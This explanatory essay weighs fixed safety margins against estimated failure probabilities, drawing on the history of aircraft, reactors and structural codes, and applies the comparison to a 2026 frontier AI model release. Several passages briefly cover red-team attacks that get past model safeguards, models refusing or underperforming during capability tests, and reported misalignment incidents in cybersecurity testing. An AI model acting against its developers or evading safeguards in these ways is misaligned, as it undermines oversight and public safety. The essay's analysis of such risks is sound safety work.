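# Fixed Safety Margins or Estimated Failure Probabilities for Deploying AI Systems

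## Two ways to judge that a system is safe enough

Engineers have two main ways to decide that a design is safe enough. They can keep a fixed margin between the conditions they expect and the point at which the design fails, such as by choosing a lift cable that can hold several times the weight of a full car. Or they can estimate the probability of failure and keep that estimate below a set limit, as regulators require for airliners. Engineers traditionally relied on fixed margins, but Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, describe how probability estimates are increasingly replacing them. AI companies now face the same choice each time they decide whether to release a model.

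Anthropic, an American AI company, made such a decision on 1 September 2026, when it released one frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time) under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to the general public, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions and is for users the company has vetted. One danger Anthropic had to weigh was that someone would use the model to make a biological or chemical weapon.

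Under the margin method, the company asks how far the model is from a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic's policy describes two such levels for these weapons. A model at the lower level, CB-1, can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon of a known kind. A model at the higher level, CB-2, can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. In its *System Card* (2026), which accompanied the release, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 and judged, "with some uncertainty", that it fell short of CB-2. This judgement concerns the model's distance from a dangerous level and does not include an estimate of how many people will try to build a weapon with the model's help, how many will succeed or how many others will die.

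Under the probability method, the company estimates how likely serious harm is once the model is in use. Anthropic also did this, most plainly for misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. It now puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low" because, it says, recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests have made it less certain. An aircraft engineer would expect a number and a limit to compare it with, but Anthropic's estimate is mostly in words. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, builds the case from claims that one thing is "unlikely", another "somewhat unlikely" and a third "very unlikely".

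### Margins, factors and probabilities

A safety margin is the gap designers deliberately leave between expected conditions and the point at which a system fails or becomes dangerous. A safety factor is the same margin expressed as a ratio, such as strength divided by expected load. A rope that breaks at 1,000 kilograms and carries 200 has a safety margin of 800 kilograms and a safety factor of five.

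A failure probability is the estimated chance of a defined failure per use, hour, year or lifetime. The unit matters because a one-in-a-million chance per hour is far worse than the same chance per year. The definition of failure also matters because an engine can stop without the aircraft crashing. A reliability target is the highest failure probability a design may have. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

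The two kinds of quantity are closely related, and a small calculation by Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, makes the relation visible. Take a structure whose strength averages 50 units and a load that averages 20. The safety margin between the averages is 30 and the safety factor is 2.5. Strength and load both vary, each along a bell curve, with standard deviations of 10 and 4. The structure fails whenever the load exceeds the strength. The difference between them also follows a bell curve, with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of √(10² + 4²), or about 10.8. Failure therefore begins about 2.8 standard deviations below the average:

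P(failure) = Φ(−30 / √(10² + 4²)) ≈ 0.0027

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The structure's failure probability is about 1 in 370. For more complicated structures, engineers likewise add up the probability of every combination of conditions in which the structure fails.

That figure covers only variability, the scatter that people can measure by repeated observation. For example, decades of wind records show how often the strongest gust to hit a house in a year reaches a given speed, but nobody can use them to predict next winter's strongest gust. The figure leaves out ignorance, which means not knowing the right model, the right numbers to put into it, or the ways the system can fail. A homeowner who doesn't know whether the nails in the roof have rusted is ignorant in this sense, and can find out by inspecting them. Engineers usually call variability "aleatory"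 uncertainty and ignorance "epistemic" uncertainty.

The border between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the names suggest. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. The two also mix, which Li and colleagues describe as "looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality". The wind, for example, varies, and engineers know its pattern only from limited records.

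Either method can mislead an engineer who knows too little about the system. Suppose the engineer in the example has misjudged how much the strength varies, and its standard deviation is 15 instead of 10. The safety margin is still 30 and the safety factor still 2.5, but the failure probability is about 0.027, ten times the calculated value. The calculated probability would be wrong, and the safety factor, though correct, would give much less protection than anyone supposed.

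### What developers can know about an AI model

An engineer can use a bridge's drawings, which give its dimensions and grade of steel, to calculate roughly where it will give way before anyone builds it. AI developers have no comparable plan that specifies a model's abilities. They write a training procedure that automatically adjusts a vast number of numerical settings as the model processes enormous quantities of text and other data. Ziosi and colleagues list the relation between training data and the resulting abilities among the unsolved research problems. Early evidence suggests that filtering the training data can prevent a model from learning about a complex scientific field, but works poorly against simpler tendencies such as abusive language.

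Developers therefore use capability evaluations, which test whether, or how well, a model can perform a particular kind of task. Anthropic ran several on Mythos 5.1. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 in two long exercises on how to obtain a dangerous virus, and the company considers any score above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions that include images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Anthropic also had specialists work with the model on weapons scenarios and rate its help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

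The chemists' ratings vary too widely to be a good measure of how far a model is from the threshold. Still, no expert in these exercises has yet given any model the top rating, which is part of the evidence for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

A test result also depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance. A model that refuses a question, or lacks a search tool that a real attacker would have, will score below its true ability and seem further from the dangerous level than it is. Anthropic therefore gave its experts an earlier version of the model without the usual safety training, and equipped it with web search and research tools. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks, though the company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

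Safeguards are the measures that stop people from misusing a model's abilities: refusals, filters, access rules and monitoring. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model answer queries on some sensitive topics. The decision to release a model can depend on safeguards alone. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had at first considered models of this class so disruptive that no existing safeguards were adequate, and had given only a handful of organisations access. Less than three months later, it released a public version. That version was more capable than anything the company had released before, so the case for release rested on the safeguards.

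A developer can apply a safety margin to a system's safeguards as well as to its abilities. Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks than earlier models, so Anthropic chose what it called "a wider safety margin" in its filters. The filters block some harmless and borderline requests, which inconveniences legitimate users but makes a dangerous request less likely to get through.

Developers test safeguards with a red team, people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses. Attackers often succeed. Ziosi and colleagues cite one public competition that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. A successful attack in a competition does not necessarily give anyone a usable weapon, so developers also grade how serious each breach is. Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity breach in Fable 5.1.

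A developer ties these activities together in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a limit is reached. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, the source of the CB-1 and CB-2 levels. Those levels are capability thresholds, abilities at which a developer must add protections or stop. A framework can instead use risk thresholds, which are explicit limits on the estimated probability and severity of harm. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, explains why developers mostly chose capability thresholds. Aviation regulators can draw on data about past failures and on well-understood failure modes. AI developers have little such history, may face new kinds of failure, and struggle to model how a system and society will affect each other. The Forum called capability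 thresholds an effective compromise that is easier to measure than risk but only an indirect proxy for it.

A safety margin is easier to measure than a failure probability, but it is still hard to measure for an AI system. A bridge engineer can put a figure on both the expected load and the breaking load. CB-2 is a description in words, so somebody has to decide which test results would meet it. The difficulty persisted when Anthropic released the next version on 9 November 2026, again as one underlying model in two forms. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews these documents at length, complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that such assessments remain "a function of vibes" and asked what higher score would have triggered the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz still agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 and thought the process leads to good decisions most of the time.

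The same review disputes a different judgment, about how far AI is automating AI research. METR, an outside evaluator, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In September, Anthropic had concluded that it had not crossed this threshold, partly because it saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. If the two measures are even roughly comparable, the estimated range includes the limit of 2, which leaves no safety margin.

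### Where the two methods meet

An engineer can use both methods together. One way is to calibrate a safety margin to a target failure probability. Suppose the engineer in the earlier calculation wants a failure probability of one in a million and can change only the average strength. Solving the same formula for average strength gives about 71 units, or a safety factor of roughly 3.6. The builder then works with a simple ratio derived from the target probability. Reactor engineers have combined the methods in another way. *Robustness of Decision Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* describes a US Department of Energy programme that supports decisions on extending the life of nuclear plants. The programme's analysts examine the safety margin using a probability distribution for component performance, where conventional analysis would use fixed values.

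A probability limit can also have a safety margin. A designer who must stay below one failure in a million may aim for one in ten million, because the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly calls for a safety margin on limits for AI risk. Ziosi and colleagues explain that this margin allows for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that missed some of a model's abilities, and users who get around safeguards. They also find that developers often leave it out.

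Doorn and Hansson conclude that the methods complement each other. They consider probability estimates particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging how much a protective measure achieves. But they think that in most applications uncertainty keeps these estimates from being objective probabilities of failure, and that safety factors are indispensable against dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate.

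Harm from AI looks like a danger of that kind. Nobody knows how often frontier models will contribute to a catastrophe, and the rate can change after release as users find new methods and developers connect the models to new tools. This is the argument for fixed safety margins in AI. But a margin has to be measured from the point at which a model becomes dangerous, and that point may be as uncertain as the probability that the model will do harm. It is therefore unclear whether unknown and changing failure rates make fixed margins the better basis for releasing AI systems or undermine margins and probability estimates alike.

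## Safety factors and the failure probabilities behind them

Engineers used safety factors long before they could calculate a failure probability. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) traces the term to an 1858 handbook by the engineer William Rankine. In the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension. To apply it, a designer works out the greatest load a part should meet in service and makes the part strong enough to carry twice that load. The same part may need a second factor for fatigue, because a million light loads can crack metal that is strong enough to hold a single heavy one.

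Standard accounts of structural mechanics, as Hansson summarises them, list five things a safety factor should absorb:

- loads higher than the designer foresaw
- material weaker than the designer foresaw
- an imperfect theory of how the part fails
- ways of failing that nobody knows about
- human error, for instance in the design

The first two are mostly variability, which an engineer with enough measurements could describe with probabilities. The other three are ignorance or mistakes. Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could account for the chance that it is wrong. This is partly why Doorn and Hansson want to keep safety factors for dangers that have no meaningful probabilities.

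Nothing in the list says how large the factor should be.

### Where the aircraft factor of 1.5 came from

In 1900 Wilbur Wright told his father that he was building his flying machine to hold about five times his own weight. American rules now require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times its limit load, which is roughly the greatest load designers expect in service. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history written for the US Air Force, draws mainly on accounts by two engineers who had worked on the early rules.

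In the 1920s American aircraft designers assumed a safety factor of about 2 over the loads a pilot would probably reach, but they had few measurements to support it. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled a PW-1 fighter up so sharply that its wings carried 7.8 times their normal load. The aircraft's design figure, at which the structure might break, was 8.5 times the normal load, so the safety factor in that manoeuvre was about 1.1.

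Around 1930, engineers measured the loads on the tail of another fighter, the PW-9, and found they reached two-thirds of the design loads. One report assumed the proper factor was 2 and concluded that the design loads should increase. A second report assumed the proper factor was 1.5 and took the same measurements as support. The Army Air Corps had already begun using 1.5 for tails, and in March 1934 it made that factor a general requirement. By then, aircraft regularly flew at two-thirds of their design load without damage. A. Epstein, one of the two engineers, later called the origin of the factor "an opinion of what was representative of service flight operations".

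Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, reject the popular explanation that 1.5 came from the ratio between the stress that breaks aluminium and the stress that permanently deforms it. The ratio was about 1.5 for an aluminium alloy that came into use in the 1930s, but the Air Corps had adopted its factor for tails before then. The ratio was about 1.7 for an older aluminium alloy and about 1.3 for a common aircraft steel.

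The three NASA engineers also disagree with much of Hansson's list. They think the aircraft factor covers loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analyst assumed but still within tolerance. A Boeing 747 that fell 30,000 feet out of control in 1985 survived forces of up to 5g, but a Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in 1966 when it met a gust far beyond its design limit. The engineers say the factor does not cover faulty analysis, manufacturing mistakes or variation in the material, which is handled separately with statistically derived strength values, so it is luck if the spare strength saves an aircraft with a misdrilled hole.

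Engineers at the Air Corps' own development centre disagreed in 1939. The head of its structures branch was considering lowering the factor, but dropped the idea after hearing that it reflected many uncertainties, including fatigue and inaccurate stress analysis. Better analysis is a reason to lower the factor of 1.5 only if the factor partly covers bad analysis, rather than just excess loads. Zipay and colleagues estimate that a factor of 1.25 would save about a tenth of an aircraft's structural weight.

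### One factor, two very different risks

A safety factor also does not determine how likely the structure is to fail. Suppose a steel bar has an average strength of 200 units and carries an average load of 100, giving it a safety factor of 2. Its strength R and load S vary independently, each following a bell curve. The bar fails when the difference M = R − S is below zero.

As in the introduction's example, M follows a bell curve. Its average is μ_R − μ_S, the average strength minus the average load, which here is 100. Its standard deviation is √(σ_R² + σ_S²), where σ_R and σ_S are those of strength and load, because the variances of independent quantities add. The reliability index, written β, is the number of these standard deviations between the average of M and zero:

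β = (μ_R − μ_S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

Failure begins β standard deviations below the average, so the failure probability is Φ(−β). In the introduction's example β was about 2.8.

With 10% scatter in both quantities, the standard deviations are 20 and 10:

β = 100 / √(20² + 10²) ≈ 4.5, and P(failure) ≈ 0.000004

With 30% scatter they are 60 and 30:

β = 100 / √(60² + 30²) ≈ 1.5, and P(failure) ≈ 0.07

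The first bar has about a 4 in a million chance of failing, and the second has about a 7 in 100 chance. The second is more than 17,000 times as likely to fail, but both have a safety factor of 2, so a designer who knows only the factor cannot tell which one is riskier.

The civil engineer Alfred Freudenthal made this kind of criticism from 1947 onward. His *Safety and the Probability of Structural Failure* (1956) set out procedures for calculating safety factors from the expected variation in loads and materials. In a later paper, *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, he rejected designing for zero probability of failure as unrealistic. He treated the safety factor as a statistical quantity because two bars made to the same drawing will differ in strength and meet different loads, so their ratios of strength to load also differ. By 1965 the American Society of Civil Engineers had a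 committee on the subject, and Freudenthal, Garretts and Shinozuka summarised its work, relating the probability of failure to the conventional safety factor.

Ignoring probabilities can also waste material. Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Papers*, gives the example of a column that holds up several floors, each of which carries its maximum load 1% of the time. If the floors' loads vary independently and change every hour, the chance that all the maxima coincide at some point in 50 years is about one in a million, even with only six floors. Designing the column for all the maximum loads at once would therefore use extra material to guard against a very unlikely event. This estimate depends heavily on the loads being independent, and a party or an evacuation could fill several floors together.

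### Partial factors and the target index

Few engineers have the time or data to do a full probability calculation for every building. The usual compromise is partial factors, which are separate safety factors for separate sources of uncertainty. The designer multiplies each load by its own factor, divides the strength of each material by another, and checks that the reduced strength exceeds the increased load.

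Separate factors matter most when loads oppose each other. Suppose a tall building's weight presses down on a column with a force of 100 while the wind pulls it up with a force of 90. A single factor of 1.5 on both gives 150 down and 135 up, and the column seems to stay in place. If the designer leaves the helpful weight at 100 and multiplies only the wind by 1.5, the net pull is 35 upward, and the column needs an anchor.

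Code writers can derive these factors from a target reliability index. In the recipe that Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, describes, the strength used for the check is

μ_R(1 − αβV)

where β is the target, V is the scatter as a fraction of the average, and α is a weight that reflects how much strength contributes to the total uncertainty. For the load the minus becomes a plus. With typical weights of 0.8 for strength and 0.7 for load, a target of 3.8 and 10% scatter in each, the designer counts on only 70% of the average strength and allows for 127% of the average load. Average strength must then be about 1.8 times average load. If the scatter in both doubles to 20%, the required ratio rises to about 3.9. The two designs have indices of about 3.9 and 3.6, so the recipe comes close to its target without hitting it exactly.

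The target of 3.8 is the usual value for a 50-year working life in the Eurocodes, the common European standards for load-bearing structures. It corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000 over the 50 years. The target rises to 4.3 where failure would have severe consequences and falls to 3.3 where it would do less harm.

Such targets derive in large part from the older safety factors. In the method Thoft-Christensen describes, code writers calculate the failure probabilities of components designed under the existing code and take a weighted average as the new target, provided that even the least reliable component has performed satisfactorily. They then search for the partial factors that keep new designs closest to that target. This works because builders have built many structures under the old codes and seen how they performed. Developers of frontier models have no comparable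 stock of old designs from which to derive a target.

Calibration narrows the spread of risks but does not remove it. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated the reliability index for 810 design cases, covering materials from steel to masonry. Under one of the three load formulas that the code permits, the weighted average was 3.74, close to the target, but individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 8 in 1,000 and 3 in a million. One reason for the spread is that the code applies the same factor of 1.5 to wind, snow and the load from occupants and furniture, though some of these loads are much less certain than others. When Köhler and colleagues used separate factors of 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for occupants and furniture, and lowered the factor for permanent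 loads from 1.35 to 1.19, the standard deviation of the index fell from 0.46 to 0.24. Freudenthal's objection to a single factor therefore still applies, in a milder form, to a code with several.

The other two permitted formulas give an average index of about 3.5, which implies more than twice the failure probability. Countries have used different formulas for about twenty years, and Köhler and colleagues know of no evidence that any of them has led to more failures. Collapses may be too rare to reveal a difference. The calculated probabilities may also be a poor guide to how often real buildings fail.

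### How far to trust the calculated probability

A very small failure probability depends on the extreme ends, or tails, of the curves for strength and load, where engineers have the fewest measurements. Engineers often cannot tell from tests on a material which of several similar curves is right. Hansson, citing earlier work by Ove Ditlevsen, notes that the choice of curve makes little difference in the middle but can make a very large difference in the tails.

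Engineers often use lognormal curves for strength because they never fall below zero. For the bar with a safety factor of 2, replacing the bell curves with lognormal curves that have the same averages and scatter changes the failure probability only from about 7 in 100 to about 5 in 100 when the scatter is 30%. When the scatter is 10%, the probability drops nearly ninefold, from about 4 in a million to less than half in a million. The choice of curve thus matters most for the safest designs. At 30% scatter, the bell curve also implies that about one bar in 2,300 has a strength below zero, which is impossible, and no safety factor, however large, could bring the calculated failure probability below that level.

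Ditlevsen showed in *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* that two probabilistic codes can be about equally justifiable and still imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude. One code could imply that a collapse costs a million euros, and the other that it costs a billion. A code writer can calculate the implied cost from the code's target reliability index by assuming that designs at that target are economically optimal, meaning that strengthening them further would cost more than it saved in expected losses from failure.

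Ditlevsen argues that engineers urgently need a standard probabilistic code, so that they at least make the same assumptions when they compare designs. The paper does not propose going back to safety factors. Others defend the calculations on similar grounds. Thoft-Christensen describes a set of Nordic targets as "operational or notional probabilities" and warns against reading them as frequencies. Vrouwenvelder treats a failure probability as a degree of belief, which lets engineers combine variability with ignorance and revise the figure after an inspection. These are good reasons to use the number for ranking designs or deciding what to inspect, but they give much less support for telling the public how many buildings will collapse.

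In the 1950s, the US Air Force tried to replace the safety factor for missiles, 1.25, with criteria based on reliability. Missiles seemed a good place to start, since they carried no crew and flew only once. According to Muller and Schmid, the necessary data never became available, and the factor was still in use in 1978. One study for the Air Force concluded that a purely statistical rule was impractical because nobody could measure a structure's reliability accurately enough to prove compliance. By contrast, engineers can check a factor of 1.5 by loading a wing to 1.5 times its limit load and seeing whether it holds. The same study acknowledged that the factor had no clear quantitative goal behind it, so there was no way to tell whether one value was better than another.

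### Gross errors

Both methods can miss gross errors, the fundamental mistakes in design, construction or use that cause most structural failures. Examples include ordering the wrong steel and overlooking a way a beam can buckle. Thorburn and MacArthur, writing as the European codes were being introduced, objected that too much emphasis on partial factors "disguises the real risk of failure", because gross error is the greatest danger to the public. Thoft-Christensen, who favours reliability calculations, agrees that gross errors cause the vast majority of failures. In one study of 120 building failures, more than 60% came from inexperience among the people doing the work.

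Thoft-Christensen gives an example in which a builder uses a weaker grade of steel by mistake. With the right steel, the average strength is 380 and the average load 230, with standard deviations of 25 and 43. This gives a reliability index of 3.02 and a failure probability of about 1.3 in 1,000. With the wrong steel, the average strength falls to 280 and the index to 1.00, and the failure probability rises to about 1 in 6. If only one structure in a hundred had the wrong steel, the overall failure probability would more than double, and those structures would account for over half of all failures. An engineer could include this mistake in the calculation if anyone knew how often builders make it, but some gross errors are of kinds that nobody has yet recognised.

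A larger safety factor helps only when the error is smaller than the margin. Another mistake on Thoft-Christensen's list is fitting 20-millimetre reinforcing bars instead of 40-millimetre ones. Bars of half the diameter contain a quarter of the steel, so a factor of 2 or even 3 would not make up for the mistake. Hansson lists human error among the things a safety factor should absorb, and a generous factor will absorb some of it. But Thoft-Christensen concludes from the analysis of many failures that slightly higher partial factors would not have prevented most of them.

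Thoft-Christensen also calculated whether building stronger structures to guard against gross errors would be worth the cost. For one simple structure, the most economical strength hardly changed as long as such errors affected fewer than 2% of cases. At 5%, a designer who ignored them would raise the total expected cost by at most 15%. The figures depend on that example's assumptions, but they suggest that money is better spent on checking, inspection and training than on extra steel.

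## Reliability targets for reactors, aircraft and spacecraft

An engineer can check a beam by comparing one strength with one load, but a nuclear reactor has thousands of pumps, valves, pipes and switches. Most of them can fail without hurting anyone, and a disaster usually takes several failures at once. Engineers therefore calculate the failure probability of such a machine from the failure probabilities of its parts, using diagrams called event trees and fault trees.

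### Event trees, fault trees and two pumps

An event tree starts with a fault, such as a pipe break that drains cooling water from a reactor, and traces what could follow. The analyst lists the systems that should respond, and the tree splits at each one according to whether it works. On one path, the reactor shuts down, the emergency pumps fail, the fuel melts and the containment building holds. The analyst multiplies the yearly frequency of the pipe break by the probability of each later step, given the steps before it, to get the path's yearly frequency. Adding up the frequencies of all paths that end in melted fuel, for every kind of initial fault, gives the yearly frequency of a core melt.

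Analysts use a fault tree to calculate the probabilities for those steps. The tree starts with a failure, such as a pump that delivers no water, and works backward to its causes. If any one of several causes is enough, they are joined by an "or" gate, and the analyst adds their probabilities when these are small. If all the causes must happen together, they are joined by an "and" gate, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided the causes are independent.

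Suppose that out of 10,000 times the reactor needs a certain pump, the motor fails to start 6 times, the valve jams 3 times, and once a maintenance crew has left the valve shut. Any of these stops the water, so the pump fails 10 times in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000. The reactor has two such pumps, and either can cool the core alone. If they fail independently, the probability of losing both is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

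or 1 in a million. But a crew that leaves one valve shut may well leave the other shut too. Say that half of these mistakes affect both pumps. Then 5% of each pump's failures have a common cause, a single event that disables several parts at once, and the sum changes:

- both pumps lost to a common cause: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005
- both pumps lost separately: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009

The total is about 5 in 100,000, roughly fifty times the first answer. A third identical pump would cut the probability to 1 in a billion if the failures were independent, but it makes almost no difference if the same mistake shuts all three valves. The owner would do better to have a second crew check the valves.

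### The Reactor Safety Study

American regulators wrote most of their reactor rules without calculating accident probabilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes this older method in its *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999). The rules required engineering margins, and safety systems that could handle a specific set of accidents called design-basis events. Regulators chose these accidents with some idea of how likely they were, but did not quantify it. They also required defence in depth, meaning several successive protections, so that safety never depends entirely on one of them.

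The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, also promoted nuclear power, and its officials wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. Engineers had neither the data nor an accepted method to prove this until the late 1960s, according to the NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that Rasmussen was counting on fault trees, more powerful computers and a growing record of reactor operation.

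The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, took 60 people three years. It put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or about 1 in 200 per year across 100 reactors. Most melts would kill nobody outside the plant, because the containment building would hold back much of the radioactivity. The study put the yearly chance that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people or more at one in a million, about the same as the chance of a meteor doing so.

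Rasmussen's team estimated that these probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five. They acknowledged that they could not prove they had found every sequence of failures, but thought they had probably not missed one that would change the total much. The NRC now says the executive summary presented the figures with an assurance that "belied its underlying uncertainty".

In 1977 the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis, including both critics and defenders of the study, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's core-melt probability was too high or too low. They were certain that its error range was too narrow, but could not say by how much. The study overstated the risk in some ways, such as giving no credit for operators who improvise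 during an accident, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. It also had flaws that made reactors look safer than they were, including a weak treatment of common-cause failures. The reviewers also doubted its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

Defenders of the figures replied in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report by the consultancy Science Applications. They argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12 and could not have understated it by as much as a factor of 4. But they also found its error bars too small by a factor of 13. Both sides therefore agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty, though they disagreed about the direction of its error.

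In January 1979 the NRC disavowed the executive summary and, in a statement quoted by the campaign group WISE, said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. After a routine fault shut the reactor down, a valve stuck open and slowly drained the cooling water, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency supply. Although WASH-1400's estimate of the total risk was in doubt, it had identified all three problems (routine disturbances, small leaks and human error) as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had pointed this out before the accident, and had said that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect it.

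### Safety goals and "risk-informed" rules

In 1986 the NRC set its first numerical goals. A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that an average person near the plant already faces. Operating the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the local population's risk of dying of cancer. According to a later NRC policy paper, the goals were not a regulation, but they influenced decisions such as whether to require improvements at existing plants.

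WASH-1400 listed the average American's chance of dying in any kind of accident as 1 in 1,600 a year, so the first goal would allow a risk of about 1 in 1.6 million. The study's estimate for reactor accidents was 1 in 5 billion, so the actual risk could have been a hundred times higher and still met the goal.

The NRC chose "risk-informed" regulation, in which officials weigh the numerical results of a risk assessment together with safety margins, defence in depth and operating experience. They can use the results to add a requirement where the old rules left a gap, or to relax one that contributes little to safety. The NRC's white paper defines a "risk-based" decision as one that rests solely on the numerical results, and does not endorse such decisions for reactors because of uncertainties such as whether the analysis is complete.

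Relaxing a rule requires more reliable risk estimates than adding one does. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected that calculated risks differed widely between near-identical plants. Sequoyah and Watts Bar, in Tennessee, have the same owner and the same basic design. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, then recalculated and found it only twice as likely. The group also said that the backup shutdown system in one common type of reactor had proved much less reliable in practice than the risk assessments indicated. If recalculation can change a plant's estimated risk that much, the estimate is weak grounds for removing a protection.

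### What failed at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake shook the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan harder than its designers had assumed. In its 2015 report, the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, found no sign that the shaking had damaged the main safety features. It credited this to Japan's conservative earthquake design, which left sufficient safety margins, but the plant had no comparable margin against flooding.

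The original tsunami defences at Fukushima Daiichi allowed for a water level of 3.1 metres, based on a 1960 earthquake in Chile. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the plant's owner, TEPCO, raised this to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres in 2002. TEPCO's *Results of the investigation regarding tsunami arrived in Fukushima Daiichi* (2011) put the water at 14 to 15 metres across most of the main building area. Even a safety factor of 2 on the higher 2002 figure would have given defences only 11.4 metres high. The designers had relied mainly on historical records, which cover a short period compared with the time between the largest earthquakes. Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9.0 earthquake was credible off Fukushima, although earthquakes that large had struck similar geological settings elsewhere.

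Defence in depth failed for the same reason as the two pumps. The plant had separate equipment for normal operation, for returning to a safe state after a disturbance, and for managing accidents. The flood disabled equipment at all three levels at once. With almost no electrical power, the operators could not keep the fuel cool, and three reactor cores melted.

Estimates of larger waves already existed. According to the IAEA, a trial calculation by TEPCO, using an earthquake model that a government body had proposed in 2002, gave flood levels similar to those of 2011. TEPCO was still evaluating the matter when the tsunami struck and had added no further protection. It had also tested a method for estimating tsunami probabilities on its Fukushima sites and reported the results in 2006. That year *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan* warned that a tsunami could exceed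 whatever height the designers chose.

Japanese engineers had little data on past tsunamis off Fukushima, so experts could reasonably have disputed any probability they calculated. But even without a precise probability, TEPCO could have seen that a wave well above the defences would disable every layer of protection. A rough estimate might have been enough to justify inexpensive steps, such as putting some backup generators on higher ground. The margin failed because the designers measured it from too small a wave, and nobody acted on the estimates in time.

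### One in a billion per flight-hour

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for a catastrophic failure comes partly from accident records. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to be no worse, so they allowed all the systems together one serious accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share:

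(1 in 10 million) ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

The target therefore applies to each catastrophic failure, and an aircraft that met it exactly for all 100 would have a total risk 100 times the target. Manufacturers use it during design, for example to decide how many independent hydraulic systems the flight controls need. They set looser limits for less serious failures. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so test flights cannot confirm the target, and testing cannot confirm it for software either.

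Regulators apply fixed rules alongside the one-in-a-billion target. No single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be. The target covers equipment and systems, while the structure has its own rules, so the wing must still carry 1.5 times its limit load. A fixed margin suits the wing because designers can measure the load on it and test it to its limit. A flight-control system can fail through thousands of combinations of faults, and no single ratio describes how close it is to failing.

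### Two numbers before Challenger

Seven astronauts died when the space shuttle Challenger broke up after launch in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

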